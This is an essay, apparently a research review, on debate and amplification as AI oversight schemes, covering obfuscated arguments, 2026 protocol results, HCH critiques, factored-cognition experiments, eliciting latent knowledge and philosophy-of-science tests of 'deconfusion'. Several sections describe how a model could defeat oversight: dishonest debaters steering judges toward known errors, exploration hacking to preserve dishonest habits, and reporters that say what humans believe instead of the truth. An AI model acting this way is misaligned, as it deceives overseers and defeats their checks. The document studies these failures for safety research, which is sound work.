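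She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a long proof may deserve trust if several of them have looked for a mistake and found none. Nobody can check a list of claims about where the factors of RSA-2048 lie in this way. Neither argument is stable, and prover-estimator debate treats them alike, even though only the one about RSA-2048 is obfuscated.

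### Results from 2026

Three papers in 2026 made it clearer what debate can and cannot achieve. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. If a circuit of a billion logic gates can compute an answer, the judge needs to inspect at most 33 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob uses 30 bits to name one that is wrong, and the judge reads three more to check it. In general, for any question that debate can decide in theory, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. But the paper returns to the assumption that debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the flaw. It shows that the judge's time isn't the main obstacle, but leaves open whether a less powerful Bob could do so.

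In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob doesn't need to know which part is false. He can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that part.

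Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that the majority decides. If the majority goes the other way, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, being wrong about a single paper would reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

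If ρ is 4 and Alice splits her claims five times, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. With about 3,000 debates, he will catch her 95% of the time. That is far fewer debates than there are claims at the bottom of the complete argument, which has about 9.5 billion of them if each split has 99 parts.

The guarantee is also stronger than the one from 2025, which held only on average over many questions and required Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

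Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d splits, any reliable method needs roughly ρᵈ human judgments. When every part of an argument is necessary, ρ is the number of parts and ρᵈ is the number of claims at the bottom, so humans must check a large share of those claims. This proves, for arguments of this type, the conclusion that Barnes and Christiano reached from their experiments.

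The proof treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that people answer questions but nobody can see how they reach their answers. It also assumes that Bob learns about the claims only by asking for such judgments or talking to Alice. An AI that has learned to recognize bad lemmas knows more than this, so the theorem doesn't rule out Barnes's second hope. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

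A result from July bears more directly on whether this research is useful without debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) removed Bob. They proved that a weak checker can verify the work of a single untrusted AI if changing a small share of the human judgments would not change the result. The checker tests a few judgments at random and uses cryptographic methods to verify the rest of the computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could often make a task this robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They also cite an earlier proof that a single AI can't efficiently convince a checker of the result of every computation, because some results depend on every judgment being right.

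Their method requires a fixed description of the computation at the start, whereas the protocol of Li and colleagues lets Alice break up her claims as she goes. Neither method covers everything the other does, but both depend on nearly the same property of the argument, and one of them involves no debate.

### The belief that researchers gave up

Barnes and Christiano had believed that debate or amplification could verify any claim with an argument that people could follow step by step, however long the argument was. They abandoned this belief and called it "overly optimistic." The belief was about oversight in general, so the correction matters to anyone who plans to trust long AI-written arguments after checking only parts of them.

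It is less clear how much credit the experiments deserve. Barnes and Christiano point out that Irving and others had raised the general worry several years earlier, when they noticed that perfect play might take more computing than any debater has. The new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest debate. Before then, one could regard the problem as a cryptographic curiosity. The experiments showed that a known problem might be common, and later theorists explained which arguments it affects.

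The confusion, in Soares's sense, was about how a weak judge can rely on an argument that is too long to check. Researchers can now say that checking a small part is enough if the conclusion would survive many errors. If one error could overturn it, the judge needs some other reason to think that the debaters would have found the error. In 2018 debate's designers asked whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers can now ask more exactly whether what an AI knows can usually be put into stable arguments and, where it can't, whether anyone can tell that the AI would have noticed a flaw.

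Nobody has answered either half for the questions people would most want to ask an advanced AI. Barnes and the researchers she was replying to agreed that they needed better experiments to find out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical arguments may be unstable but checkable in Lean, while arguments from scientific evidence may be mostly stable and suit debate. They call this an optimistic hope. A long plan for running a company or designing a computer system may depend on thousands of details being right, and most of them can't be written in Lean. Even a perfect protocol for arguments would leave the harder problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting at a model's knowledge when the model has no argument for it that people could follow.

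## Other confusions that debate and amplification research is said to have resolved

The obfuscated argument problem is a favorable example for the deconfusion argument because researchers held a definite belief and gave it up. People also credit work on debate and amplification with clearing up broader confusions, and this section covers five of them. A confusion counts as resolved here only if supporters and critics of the two schemes now agree on the answer. It counts as relocated if research has moved the difficulty to a more precise question without answering it. Otherwise, it counts as unresolved.

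### Whether a tree of trustworthy people is trustworthy

The hope for HCH depends on the inference that if the people in the tree mean well, the whole tree will give good answers. Yudkowsky attacked this inference in March 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky didn't think Christiano would defend the inference in that form, and he warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding. But he couldn't see what Christiano would replace it with.

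Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's story of the Chinese Room, in which a person who knows only English follows written instructions for handling symbols, and the room produces fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. The person can't control the room's replies, even to order the food they like. Similarly, if kind people operate the parts of a computer without knowing what it is computing, their kindness doesn't affect the result.

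Yudkowsky then proposed a test in which each member of the tree lives for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that nobody can understand well enough to use without calculus. Perhaps they could do it by following steps that none of them understood, but then none of them could tell whether the tree was using the method for good or evil.

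Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but argued that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that weren't optimizing for anything harmful, combine them in a way that added ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat.

A commenter accused Christiano of willful blindness, since even ordinary organizations have members with conflicting aims. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the harmful pressure but hadn't claimed to have done so. He listed three ways it could return: people in the tree might have to run powerful searches to keep up with competitors, some messages might spread because they are good at spreading, and a person in the tree might occasionally start pursuing a harmful goal.

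Wentworth later gave an example of how messages could spread this way. Somebody far down the tree ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument attached. If the argument is catchy, each person passes it up to the next. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the catchiest have the best chance of reaching the top, even if everyone is honest and doing their best.

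Wei Dai was also skeptical of HCH, but he doubted that the failures of human organizations were good evidence against it. Economists mostly explain those failures by assuming that people want different things, while HCH consists of copies of one person whose labor is free. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely and wanted the same thing, but they didn't know how much each outing was worth to the others, so they spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. They stopped when they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

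Christiano also paid people to find problems with amplification. *Prize for probable problems* describes the aim as "a slightly better understanding of the challenges." Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction) in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to an argument that making a tree harder to trick than its members is probably more difficult than it seems. Both objections concern properties that a tree might not inherit from the people in it.

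The original inference is resolved because both sides reject it. One later defender of factored cognition thought its proponents would probably all agree that understandable pieces can add up to a system nobody understands. The defender also thought people can choose to combine the pieces well, as engineers do when they build complicated machines.

Whether anyone can do this for a tree of minds is the original problem in a new place. Supporters of amplification hope to proceed in small steps, so that the system being trained is never much smarter than the trusted system supervising it. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, guessed Yudkowsky would respond that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that developers are unlikely to have it. On this view, even a dim aligned AI might have to come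 from a learning process powerful enough to produce dangerous goals of its own.

### Whether hard thinking splits into small parts

Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky had a real disagreement about whether people can split up hard thinking. He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then run experiments with those tasks.

In the comments on their exchange, a supporter of amplification asked whether 100,000 scientists working one week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. A skeptic thought they probably could, because a week is long enough to absorb what earlier scientists had learned and add to it. But the skeptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, even though together they would do thousands of times as much work. The skeptic thought they could succeed only as "human transistors,"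 each performing one step of a computation that none of them understood. Using them that way would bring back Yudkowsky's objection.

The supporter considered which abilities might be impossible to split. A tree could replace a flash of insight with a search through many possible solutions, as long as its members could safely check each one piece by piece. A skill acquired through long practice is harder to replace because it is stored in a person's brain and doesn't fit into short messages, so the tree would have to learn it from the beginning.

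*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which 103 programmers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to somebody new. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems. On one problem, 41 people in a row failed to get past a mistake in a single line of code.

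Some players used up their ten minutes reading what others had tried. One of them reported making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But Goldhaber didn't think the experiment provided much evidence about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

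Ought (2020), a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, split the checking of an argument among judges. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge, who hadn't read the review, saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

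Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges evaluated the most detailed arguments, 11 claims passed and 10 of those were true, but the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. These results come from the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. With two other settings that Ought reports, only 60% of the claims that passed were true, compared with 49% for random guessing.

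Ought also looked at nine false claims that passed under one of these settings. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats." Ebert meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Anyone who read the review could work this out, but the second expert couldn't show it with quotations, which were too short to contain the relevant fact.

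Ought hoped that larger trees would do better. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results to other alignment researchers. Dai later commented that the results didn't seem conclusive and that he couldn't find further updates. Another researcher pointed out that Ought had chosen ambitious tasks on which success would support a safety argument. Failure on such tasks wouldn't show that factored cognition is false.

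In the 2018 discussion, one participant predicted that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations of people breaking up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization. When somebody checked two years later, the participant pointed to experiments on easier physics questions and admitted that progress was "much slower than I had hoped."

Language models have since done much better on tasks that somebody already knows how to split. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will, on average, make its first mistake after about 100 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that made over a million moves without a mistake. The system treated each move as a separate task, took a vote among several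 answers, and threw out answers that looked suspicious.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares nine models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to one near the frontier. They all scored the same on tasks the researchers had split up. On the one task that did not split, scores still depended on the model.

These results show that splitting a task can make weak workers very reliable. But a simple, well-known procedure gives the next move in Towers of Hanoi, so nobody had to discover how to split the task. Wentworth observes that assembly lines already prove that some work can be split. For him, the question is whether people could solve alignment without running into a problem that can't be split.

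This confusion is unresolved, but supporters and skeptics have replaced a vague question about hard thinking in general with better ones. They now ask how small the pieces can be, who decides how to split the task, and whether a system made of such pieces could keep up with one trained without any splitting.

### Two gaps

In 2021 Shlegeris split this last question into two, each about a gap. He started from what he called the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system developers could get by training it only for results. The first gap is between this benchmark and the best that a scheme such as amplification could achieve if everything went well. The second is between that ideal and what developers could actually build.

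Shlegeris thinks the first gap is real because amplification restricts a system to reasoning people can follow in small steps. A system without this restriction could use concepts that people learn slowly or can't learn at all. The second gap comes from more practical difficulties, such as contractors labeling data carelessly, or the possibility that the best way to train a powerful AI won't fit the scheme's structure.

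People who accept factored cognition believe the first gap is close to zero. Others expect that a model that behaves well on tasks people can check will also behave well on tasks they can't, which would close the first gap for reasons unrelated to the scheme. Both groups have reason to work on the second gap. Pessimists like those at MIRI think the first gap is so large that closing the second would hardly matter. So two researchers could agree on how well a debate experiment will go and still disagree on whether to run it.

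Some readers disagreed with how Shlegeris sorted the difficulties. He put problems like finding the flaw in the argument about RSA-2048 into the second gap, with the careless contractors. Rohin Shah would have put them in the first, because even a perfectly run scheme would face them. Shlegeris put them in the second to make the point that current schemes might not be good enough even if these problems never came up.

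Others questioned whether the first gap should be closed. One reader objected that Shlegeris was measuring capability. An AI that stops making paperclips when people tell it to will always make fewer than one that doesn't, so alignment research ought to create such a gap. Another suggested that an aligned AI doesn't have to match the benchmark if it is much better than people at alignment research, because it could do the remaining alignment research itself. The reply was that the aligned AI might be racing an unaligned AI that does capabilities research, which is probably easier.

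Shlegeris gave a 30% chance that, before anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities, researchers would find a scheme that clearly solves most of the problems with existing schemes. Shah put the chance at perhaps 20% if the scheme had to work without relying on what experiments happen to show about real models.

### What it means to learn everything a model knows

Barnes told Filan that an alignment method should aim to let people know everything the model knows. If it succeeded, they could ask the model whether it was deceiving them. They could also use its knowledge for their own purposes, so the model would have no advantage over them. Barnes was less sure that people need to know that much. She also noted that this wouldn't prevent accidents caused by the model's own ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are.

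The aim depends on what it means for a network to know something, which is unclear because a network doesn't contain a list of its beliefs. Barnes and Christiano's partial answer is that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should tell people what those consequences are. They refer readers to two of Christiano's ideas for the rest.

The first, ascription universality, doesn't require deciding what the model really believes. Roughly, a supervisor is universal with respect to the model if learning the model's beliefs would never improve the supervisor's own answers, under any reasonable interpretation of the model's computations as beliefs. This is a standard for supervisors, but it includes no method for building one that meets it, and it leaves open which interpretations are reasonable.

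Christiano's second idea, inaccessible information, explains why such a supervisor is hard to build. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next, partly by representing what she is thinking. Developers can train it to predict well by comparing its predictions with what she says. But they can't check its answers to the question "What is Alice thinking?", so if they train it on that question, they will reward whatever sounds right to them.

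In 2021 ARC framed this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video would think the diamond was safe, but the AI may know it is gone. Developers therefore train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions about what happened.

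The reporter could learn to report either what the AI knows or what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever that person would be right, so they do equally well on every example that people can label correctly. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and the developers wanted a reporter for those cases.

Debate might help with some of this knowledge. Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalizing from data. Debate is meant for the first. But a model might instead trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, one debater could say how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and the other could challenge one of the figures. Barnes said neither would remember the figures, though, because an efficient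 learner throws that information away.

ARC's researchers usually think about a single small step of training, assuming they have a good reporter before the step and asking how to find a good one afterward. Soares objected that an AI might gain its most important abilities in other ways, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genetic change. An ARC researcher answered that the group had considered several such possibilities, including a model that searches internally for better ways of thinking, and that some posed real problems but none seemed fatal.

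Researchers have replaced the confusion about what a model knows with a more specific unsolved problem. The original aim sounded like asking a question and listening to the answer. Now they have a specific pair of reporters that they don't know how to tell apart. Some people are unimpressed, including the AlphaZero researcher who ranked debate higher. But the difficulty doesn't depend on debate or amplification, and it affects any developer who trains a model to answer questions and can't check some of the answers.

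### Whether the players try to win

Even if honesty wins at debate, we can conclude that a model trained by debate will be honest only by also assuming that training finds the winning strategy and that the trained model keeps using it in new situations. These assumptions are easy to overlook. Theorems about debate mostly concern the best strategies in the game and provide little information about either assumption.

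Yudkowsky raised part of this difficulty in 2018 under the name "X-and-only-X." An AI that does X is easier to train than one that does X and only X. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily check that the program works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

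Christiano preferred to say that training selects only for X but can produce an agent that is itself trying to achieve something else, Y. That agent's actions then serve both X and Y. Inner alignment rests on this distinction between what training rewards and what the trained system is trying to achieve.

Yudkowsky was interested in amplification because it seemed to offer a way around the problem. A perfect imitation of a good person would have no hidden aims, because the person has none. But he thought perfect imitation would be harder to achieve than superhuman performance, just as a program that played Go exactly like Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century master, would be harder to build than one that beat him. An imitation that merely fooled human examiners could hide anything they couldn't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it.

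He hoped to solve the problem in two steps, both of which he considered hard. A smarter overseer with access to a model's thinking would detect actions that had hidden purposes, and other methods would find the situations in which the model was most likely to behave badly. He needed both because amplification alone doesn't ensure good behavior in unusual situations. Shah made the same point in response to Shlegeris, writing that even if factored cognition were true, basic amplification would guarantee good behavior only on average, and only in situations like those seen in training.

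They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a system want what training rewards. Like Soares, Yudkowsky pointed to the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want. Christiano thought this showed only that the problem exists. No one was trying to prevent the mismatch during evolution, whereas developers can test a model in situations where the intended goal and other likely goals would lead to different actions. He also thought it would be easier to train an AI to accept correction than to give it one precise goal, just as it is easier to breed a docile animal than one that cares about something complicated.

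Exploration hacking, which one UK AISI researcher suspected was a larger part of inner alignment than expected, can happen because training reinforces only what a model does. Suppose a debater has a dishonest habit that training would remove if the debater tried honesty and was rewarded for it. If it tries the honest move in one game out of a thousand, a million games provide about a thousand examples to reinforce. If it tries the move in one game out of a trillion, the chance of even one example in a million games is about one in a million, so the habit will almost certainly survive even if the rules reward honesty perfectly.

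The researcher found this possibility encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. They also thought learning theory, the mathematical study of how well systems learn from examples, might be useful for analyzing the errors that would remain.

Both sides accept the distinction between reward and learned goals, but the problem is unresolved. If the suggestion about exploration hacking is right, part of the problem becomes whether a model tries a wide enough range of strategies, which is a more specific question than what the model wants. But this is one researcher's tentative opinion, and a model that tried every strategy and won honestly throughout training might still pursue something else afterward.

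### What to assume about human error

A theorem about debate can show that the game leads to a question simple enough for a person to answer, but as Barnes told Filan, it still has to assume something about whether the person will answer correctly.

The most convenient assumption is that people make mistakes but don't lean toward the wrong answer. If judges are right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time, so a laboratory can make up for weak judges by hiring more of them.

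Ought's judges made a different kind of mistake, which was to lean toward believing what they read. On most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Several judges could also miss the same gap in the evidence. If most people get a question wrong for the same reason, asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The Towers of Hanoi system had a similar problem, so it threw out suspicious answers as well as taking votes.

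The researcher who wrote about exploration hacking described another approach. It starts with a computation in which people answer many questions, and it assumes that they get some fraction ε (epsilon) wrong. Nobody knows which answers are wrong, and the mistakes don't have to cancel out. The researchers then try to change the rules of debate so that the protocol can detect when a badly placed set of mistakes would reverse the final answer, in which case it should report uncertainty.

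Suppose a majority of 1,000 human judgments decides the answer, and people may be wrong about 1% of them. Ten mistakes couldn't change the outcome of a 600 to 400 result, but they could reverse one of 505 to 495, so in that case the protocol should report the answer as unknown. This requirement is close to the stability condition for long arguments, and like that condition it can be useful without debate.

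The fraction ε also depends on which questions people are asked. If 1% of ordinary questions mislead people, 100 questions picked at random should include about one that does. But a dishonest debater who knows which questions mislead people will try to end every debate on one of them, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time.

One reader of the UK agenda doubted that anyone could define systematic error first and apply the definition afterward. The reader asked which errors would not count as systematic, given a detailed enough model of how people think. Fully accounting for human error might be as hard as solving alignment. The researcher who had described the new approach granted that it still needed a big assumption about people, but said that the assumption was weaker than before and that the approach had already led to proposals for specific changes to the rules.

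Here too, the research has moved the problem rather than solved it. Researchers working on these protocols, at least, now ask how often people are wrong and whether a debater can steer toward their mistakes, instead of relying on the idea that mistakes average out. They can estimate ε on questions with known answers, but they have no answer key for the questions that people would need an advanced AI to answer.

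## How to tell clarification from unfalsifiable theory

Supporters and critics of a scheme may come to agree about it because research has made them less confused, or because they read the same essays and talk mostly to one another. Anyone who defends debate and amplification research as deconfusion therefore needs better evidence than agreement.

### The charge

The claim that debate research has cleared up a confusion is a claim about what people understand. If no laboratory deploys debate, failure in use can't count against this claim. If no experiment can count against it either, the only evidence left is the researchers' sense that they understand more, which they could have even if the work had clarified nothing.

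Soares came close to admitting this about his own institute. He wrote in MIRI's 2018 update that both outsiders and staff had to judge its progress "mostly via abstract arguments," with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He added that the staff had long-term models of which small achievements indicate progress, but an outsider would have to trust those models too. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion, the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane."

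Soares apologized that his papers explained poorly what he had been confused about before. He concedes that deconfusion results tend to sound obvious once stated, so unless someone recorded the earlier confusion, readers can't tell whether a paper removed a real confusion or its author imagined one. For example, it now sounds obvious that a judge shouldn't trust a million-step argument after checking a few steps, but we know that serious people once hoped otherwise because they published that hope in 2018.

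Agreement within a small group is weak evidence for a similar reason. Soares believed that deconfusion regularly comes from small communities, and gave Faraday and Maxwell as examples. Until about 2018, MIRI hired only researchers whose taste closely matched its own, and he told readers who weren't excited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't like the new research either. Such a group may be right, but its agreement adds little evidence if MIRI chose its members partly because they agreed. Soares also reported that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why anyone had done the research. He took this to mean that they weren't getting much out of the papers, so they would lose little if MIRI kept later results private. A skeptic could answer that if careful readers are still confused, the research may not have clarified its subject yet.

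Researchers can also mistake a new name for a solution. Informed oversight is the problem of supervising an agent that knows more than its supervisor. Shah called it the application of universality he believed in most, because universality "straightforwardly fixes" the problem. But the fix is true by definition, since a universal supervisor is one who isn't missing anything the agent knows, and someone still has to build that supervisor. The word "deconfusion" is similarly easy to apply too broadly. The LessWrong forum's page *Deconfusion* gives it a narrow meaning, a branch of alignment research, and a broad one that applies to any subject and would cover most good explanations.

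The charge of unfalsifiability applies more to some kinds of research than to others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They have strong, well-established methods for checking experiments and mathematics. For conceptual research, they have to rely on "just thinking about it," as they do in philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith believes humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus and making clear progress in those fields. Debate research contains experiments, mathematics and conceptual argument, often in one paper.

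### What an observation can refute

No observation can refute a correct proof that honest debaters have a winning strategy in a particular debate game. Readers may still find that a proof is mistaken, as they did with the first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate. A definition, such as Christiano's definition of HCH, isn't true or false, though people may find the concept vague or useless.

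Evidence can count against a bridge claim, which says that a formal model matches the real systems it is meant to describe. One example is "judges make independent mistakes." Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, which is evidence against that claim.

A defender may treat the bridge claim as if it were as certain as the theorem. We know from the theorem that a judge with two perfect debaters can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to check. The bridge claim, that people could supervise very capable AI systems this way, is much more interesting but less certain. When someone attacks it, the defender may be tempted to retreat to the theorem and return to the bridge claim afterward.

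In a discussion with Shah in late 2021, Yudkowsky complained about a similar shift in meaning among people more optimistic than he was. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, he said, they picture it designing nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. The phrase "an AI that helps people" covers both pictures, but neither shows an AI that is both that powerful and that safe. His remedy was to insist on a concrete example. Shah replied that stories of AI catastrophe had often seemed just as vague to him, especially about how the AI came to be misaligned enough to cause extinction.

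The published record of that discussion begins with an earlier exchange, in which Ngo asked Yudkowsky which advance predictions his theory of consequentialism had made. The theory holds, roughly, that a system able to produce very ambitious plans must be reasoning about outcomes and ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it eventually led astronomers to Neptune. Calculus is valid whatever the planets do, so Yudkowsky thought it would be silly to ask Newton for something impressive that calculus had predicted, and sensible to ask how he knew that the planets behaved as his equations required.

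Ngo agreed about calculus but said the first question is whether the abstraction makes sense at all. Calculus is defined so clearly that it leaves little room for confusion, whereas Yudkowsky's abstraction was mostly in his own head. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from it, Ngo felt no better informed than if the financier George Soros had said the same of his theory of reflexivity. A full explanation of the abstraction would have been best, but that was difficult, so Ngo asked for predictions as a fallback, much as one might ask somebody to bet. An evocative metaphor can explain nearly anything afterward but will seldom produce impressive predictions in advance. Ngo considered evolution an intermediate case, partly an abstraction and partly a discovery about the world, and warned that people easily misapply it to things like culture.

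Yudkowsky and Ngo both have a point, and their questions suit different parts of this research. People who didn't develop the theorems about debate can still check them, so the question for those is Yudkowsky's, whether real debaters and judges behave like the ones in the proof. Ngo's question has to come first for concepts that only their inventors can apply with confidence.

### What philosophers of science would ask

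Karl Popper met a version of this problem in Vienna in 1919. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience." Popper came to think that the theory could accommodate any behavior. Whether a man drowns a child or risks his life to save one, the theory could say he is proving to himself that he dares to do it. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Nobody would otherwise have expected this to the same degree, and the theory would have been in serious trouble if it hadn't happened. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky.

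A defender of deconfusion can easily end up in Adler's position. If a debate experiment succeeds, the defender can say that the scheme looks promising, and if it fails, that everybody has learned something about the problem. Since either result would count in the research's favor, the actual result is very weak evidence for it. To avoid this, the defender has to say beforehand what result would show that the research had clarified nothing.

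Popper thought irrefutable theories could be valuable. He had no doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly, and he thought their ideas might one day become part of a testable psychology. He objected to analysts who treated their clinical cases as confirmation. By the same standard, HCH may be valuable even though no observation could refute it, but a researcher's sense of insight while thinking about HCH doesn't confirm it.

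Imre Lakatos thought Popper had overstated how readily scientists give up their theories. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a good theory because a fact contradicts it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. The value of such repairs depends on what they lead to. In what Lakatos called a progressive research programme, the theory leads people to discover facts they hadn't imagined. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did so after both men were dead. In a degenerating programme, supporters only invent explanations for things that have already happened. His example was Marxists explaining after the event why the first socialist revolution had broken out in backward Russia.

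The OpenAI team's early changes to the rules of debate look like the second kind of repair. When dishonest debaters found a trick, the team added a rule against it. This was a reasonable way to develop a game, but the team could have continued indefinitely without learning anything general. Researchers learned more from the stability condition, which requires that no small error can overturn an argument's conclusion. They introduced it to repair debate, and a nearly identical condition later turned out to matter for checking a single AI with no opponent. Lakatos might have wanted a new fact about the world rather than a mathematical surprise, but nobody designed the condition with this second use in mind.

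Lakatos's view of understanding is less helpful to defenders of deconfusion. He called understanding a state of mind, like belief, and said that a theory may have supreme scientific value "even if no one understands it." Deconfusion aims to produce this state of mind. Its defenders can reply that people who understand a problem better will act differently, and that others can observe what they do.

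Lakatos was patient with young research programmes, which may take decades to produce anything, and he saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating one as long as its record stayed public. The debate and amplification papers meet this condition, while MIRI's private research did not. Researchers who think they have a deadline will also find it harder to be this patient.

Popper and Lakatos were judging theories, but much of this research produces concepts. Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher of science, used the word "explication" for turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one," as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wanted the new concept to be simple, close enough to the old one to replace it for some purposes, and fruitful, meaning that people could use it to state general laws.

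One of the examples in Brun (2016) is hardness, which mineralogists define by which minerals scratch which. This definition lets them state a general rule that could have been false: if one mineral scratches a second, and the second scratches a third, then the first will scratch the third. Requiring a definition to be fruitful in this way helps guard against mere renaming, because a new word for the same vague idea won't support any new rule. But a fruitful definition is still open to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. The same objection applies to any theorem that assumes a judge who never gets tired, since human judges do.

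*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* summarizes Larry Laudan's theory that science aims to solve both empirical and conceptual problems. A theory has a conceptual problem if, for example, it contradicts itself, relies on ambiguous assumptions, or clashes with other accepted theories. Researchers can therefore make progress without new observations, provided they can identify the fault they removed. Saying "I used to feel confused about agency" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify a fault. The child who proved that 8 equals 0 by subtracting infinity from both sides had found one.

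Laudan's critics doubted that conceptual and empirical work separate so cleanly. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (1988) argues that empirical research is crucial to resolving conceptual problems, partly because it leads scientists to refine their concepts. The history of debate research supports this. Until they watched people argue about physics, the researchers did not fully appreciate the difference between knowing that an argument contains a flaw and knowing where it is.

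### Shimi's claim that deconfusion is checkable

Shimi anticipated the complaint that deconfusion is too fuzzy to check, and argued in 2021 that it is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. The argument relies on Shimi's condition that deconfusion always has an application. People can test an explanation of a single idea by asking whether it fits the intuitions they started with and whether it helps with the application. A new set of basic terms succeeds if people can use it to build the explanations they wanted. A translation into another field has to pass the same tests as the explanation it leads to. People may still disagree about the answers, but their disagreement is about something fixed and concrete.

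Work can fail this standard, including the essay in which Shimi proposed it. After a conversation with Soares, Shimi agreed that the essay fell short of deconfusing deconfusion because it hadn't yet made deconfusion research easier or better.

Shimi is right that naming a use for a concept lets it fail in a way that pure theory can avoid. But Shimi also accepts curiosity as a use, and people usually judge that an idea has satisfied their curiosity by feeling that they understand. A concept justified this way is again open to the charge of being unfalsifiable. Checking whether a concept fits the original intuitions has a similar weakness, since those intuitions were what people were confused about, and people with different ones will reach different verdicts. So naming a use answers the charge only if other people could notice when the concept fails at that use. If nobody deploys debate, its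 researchers have to name some other use that meets this condition.

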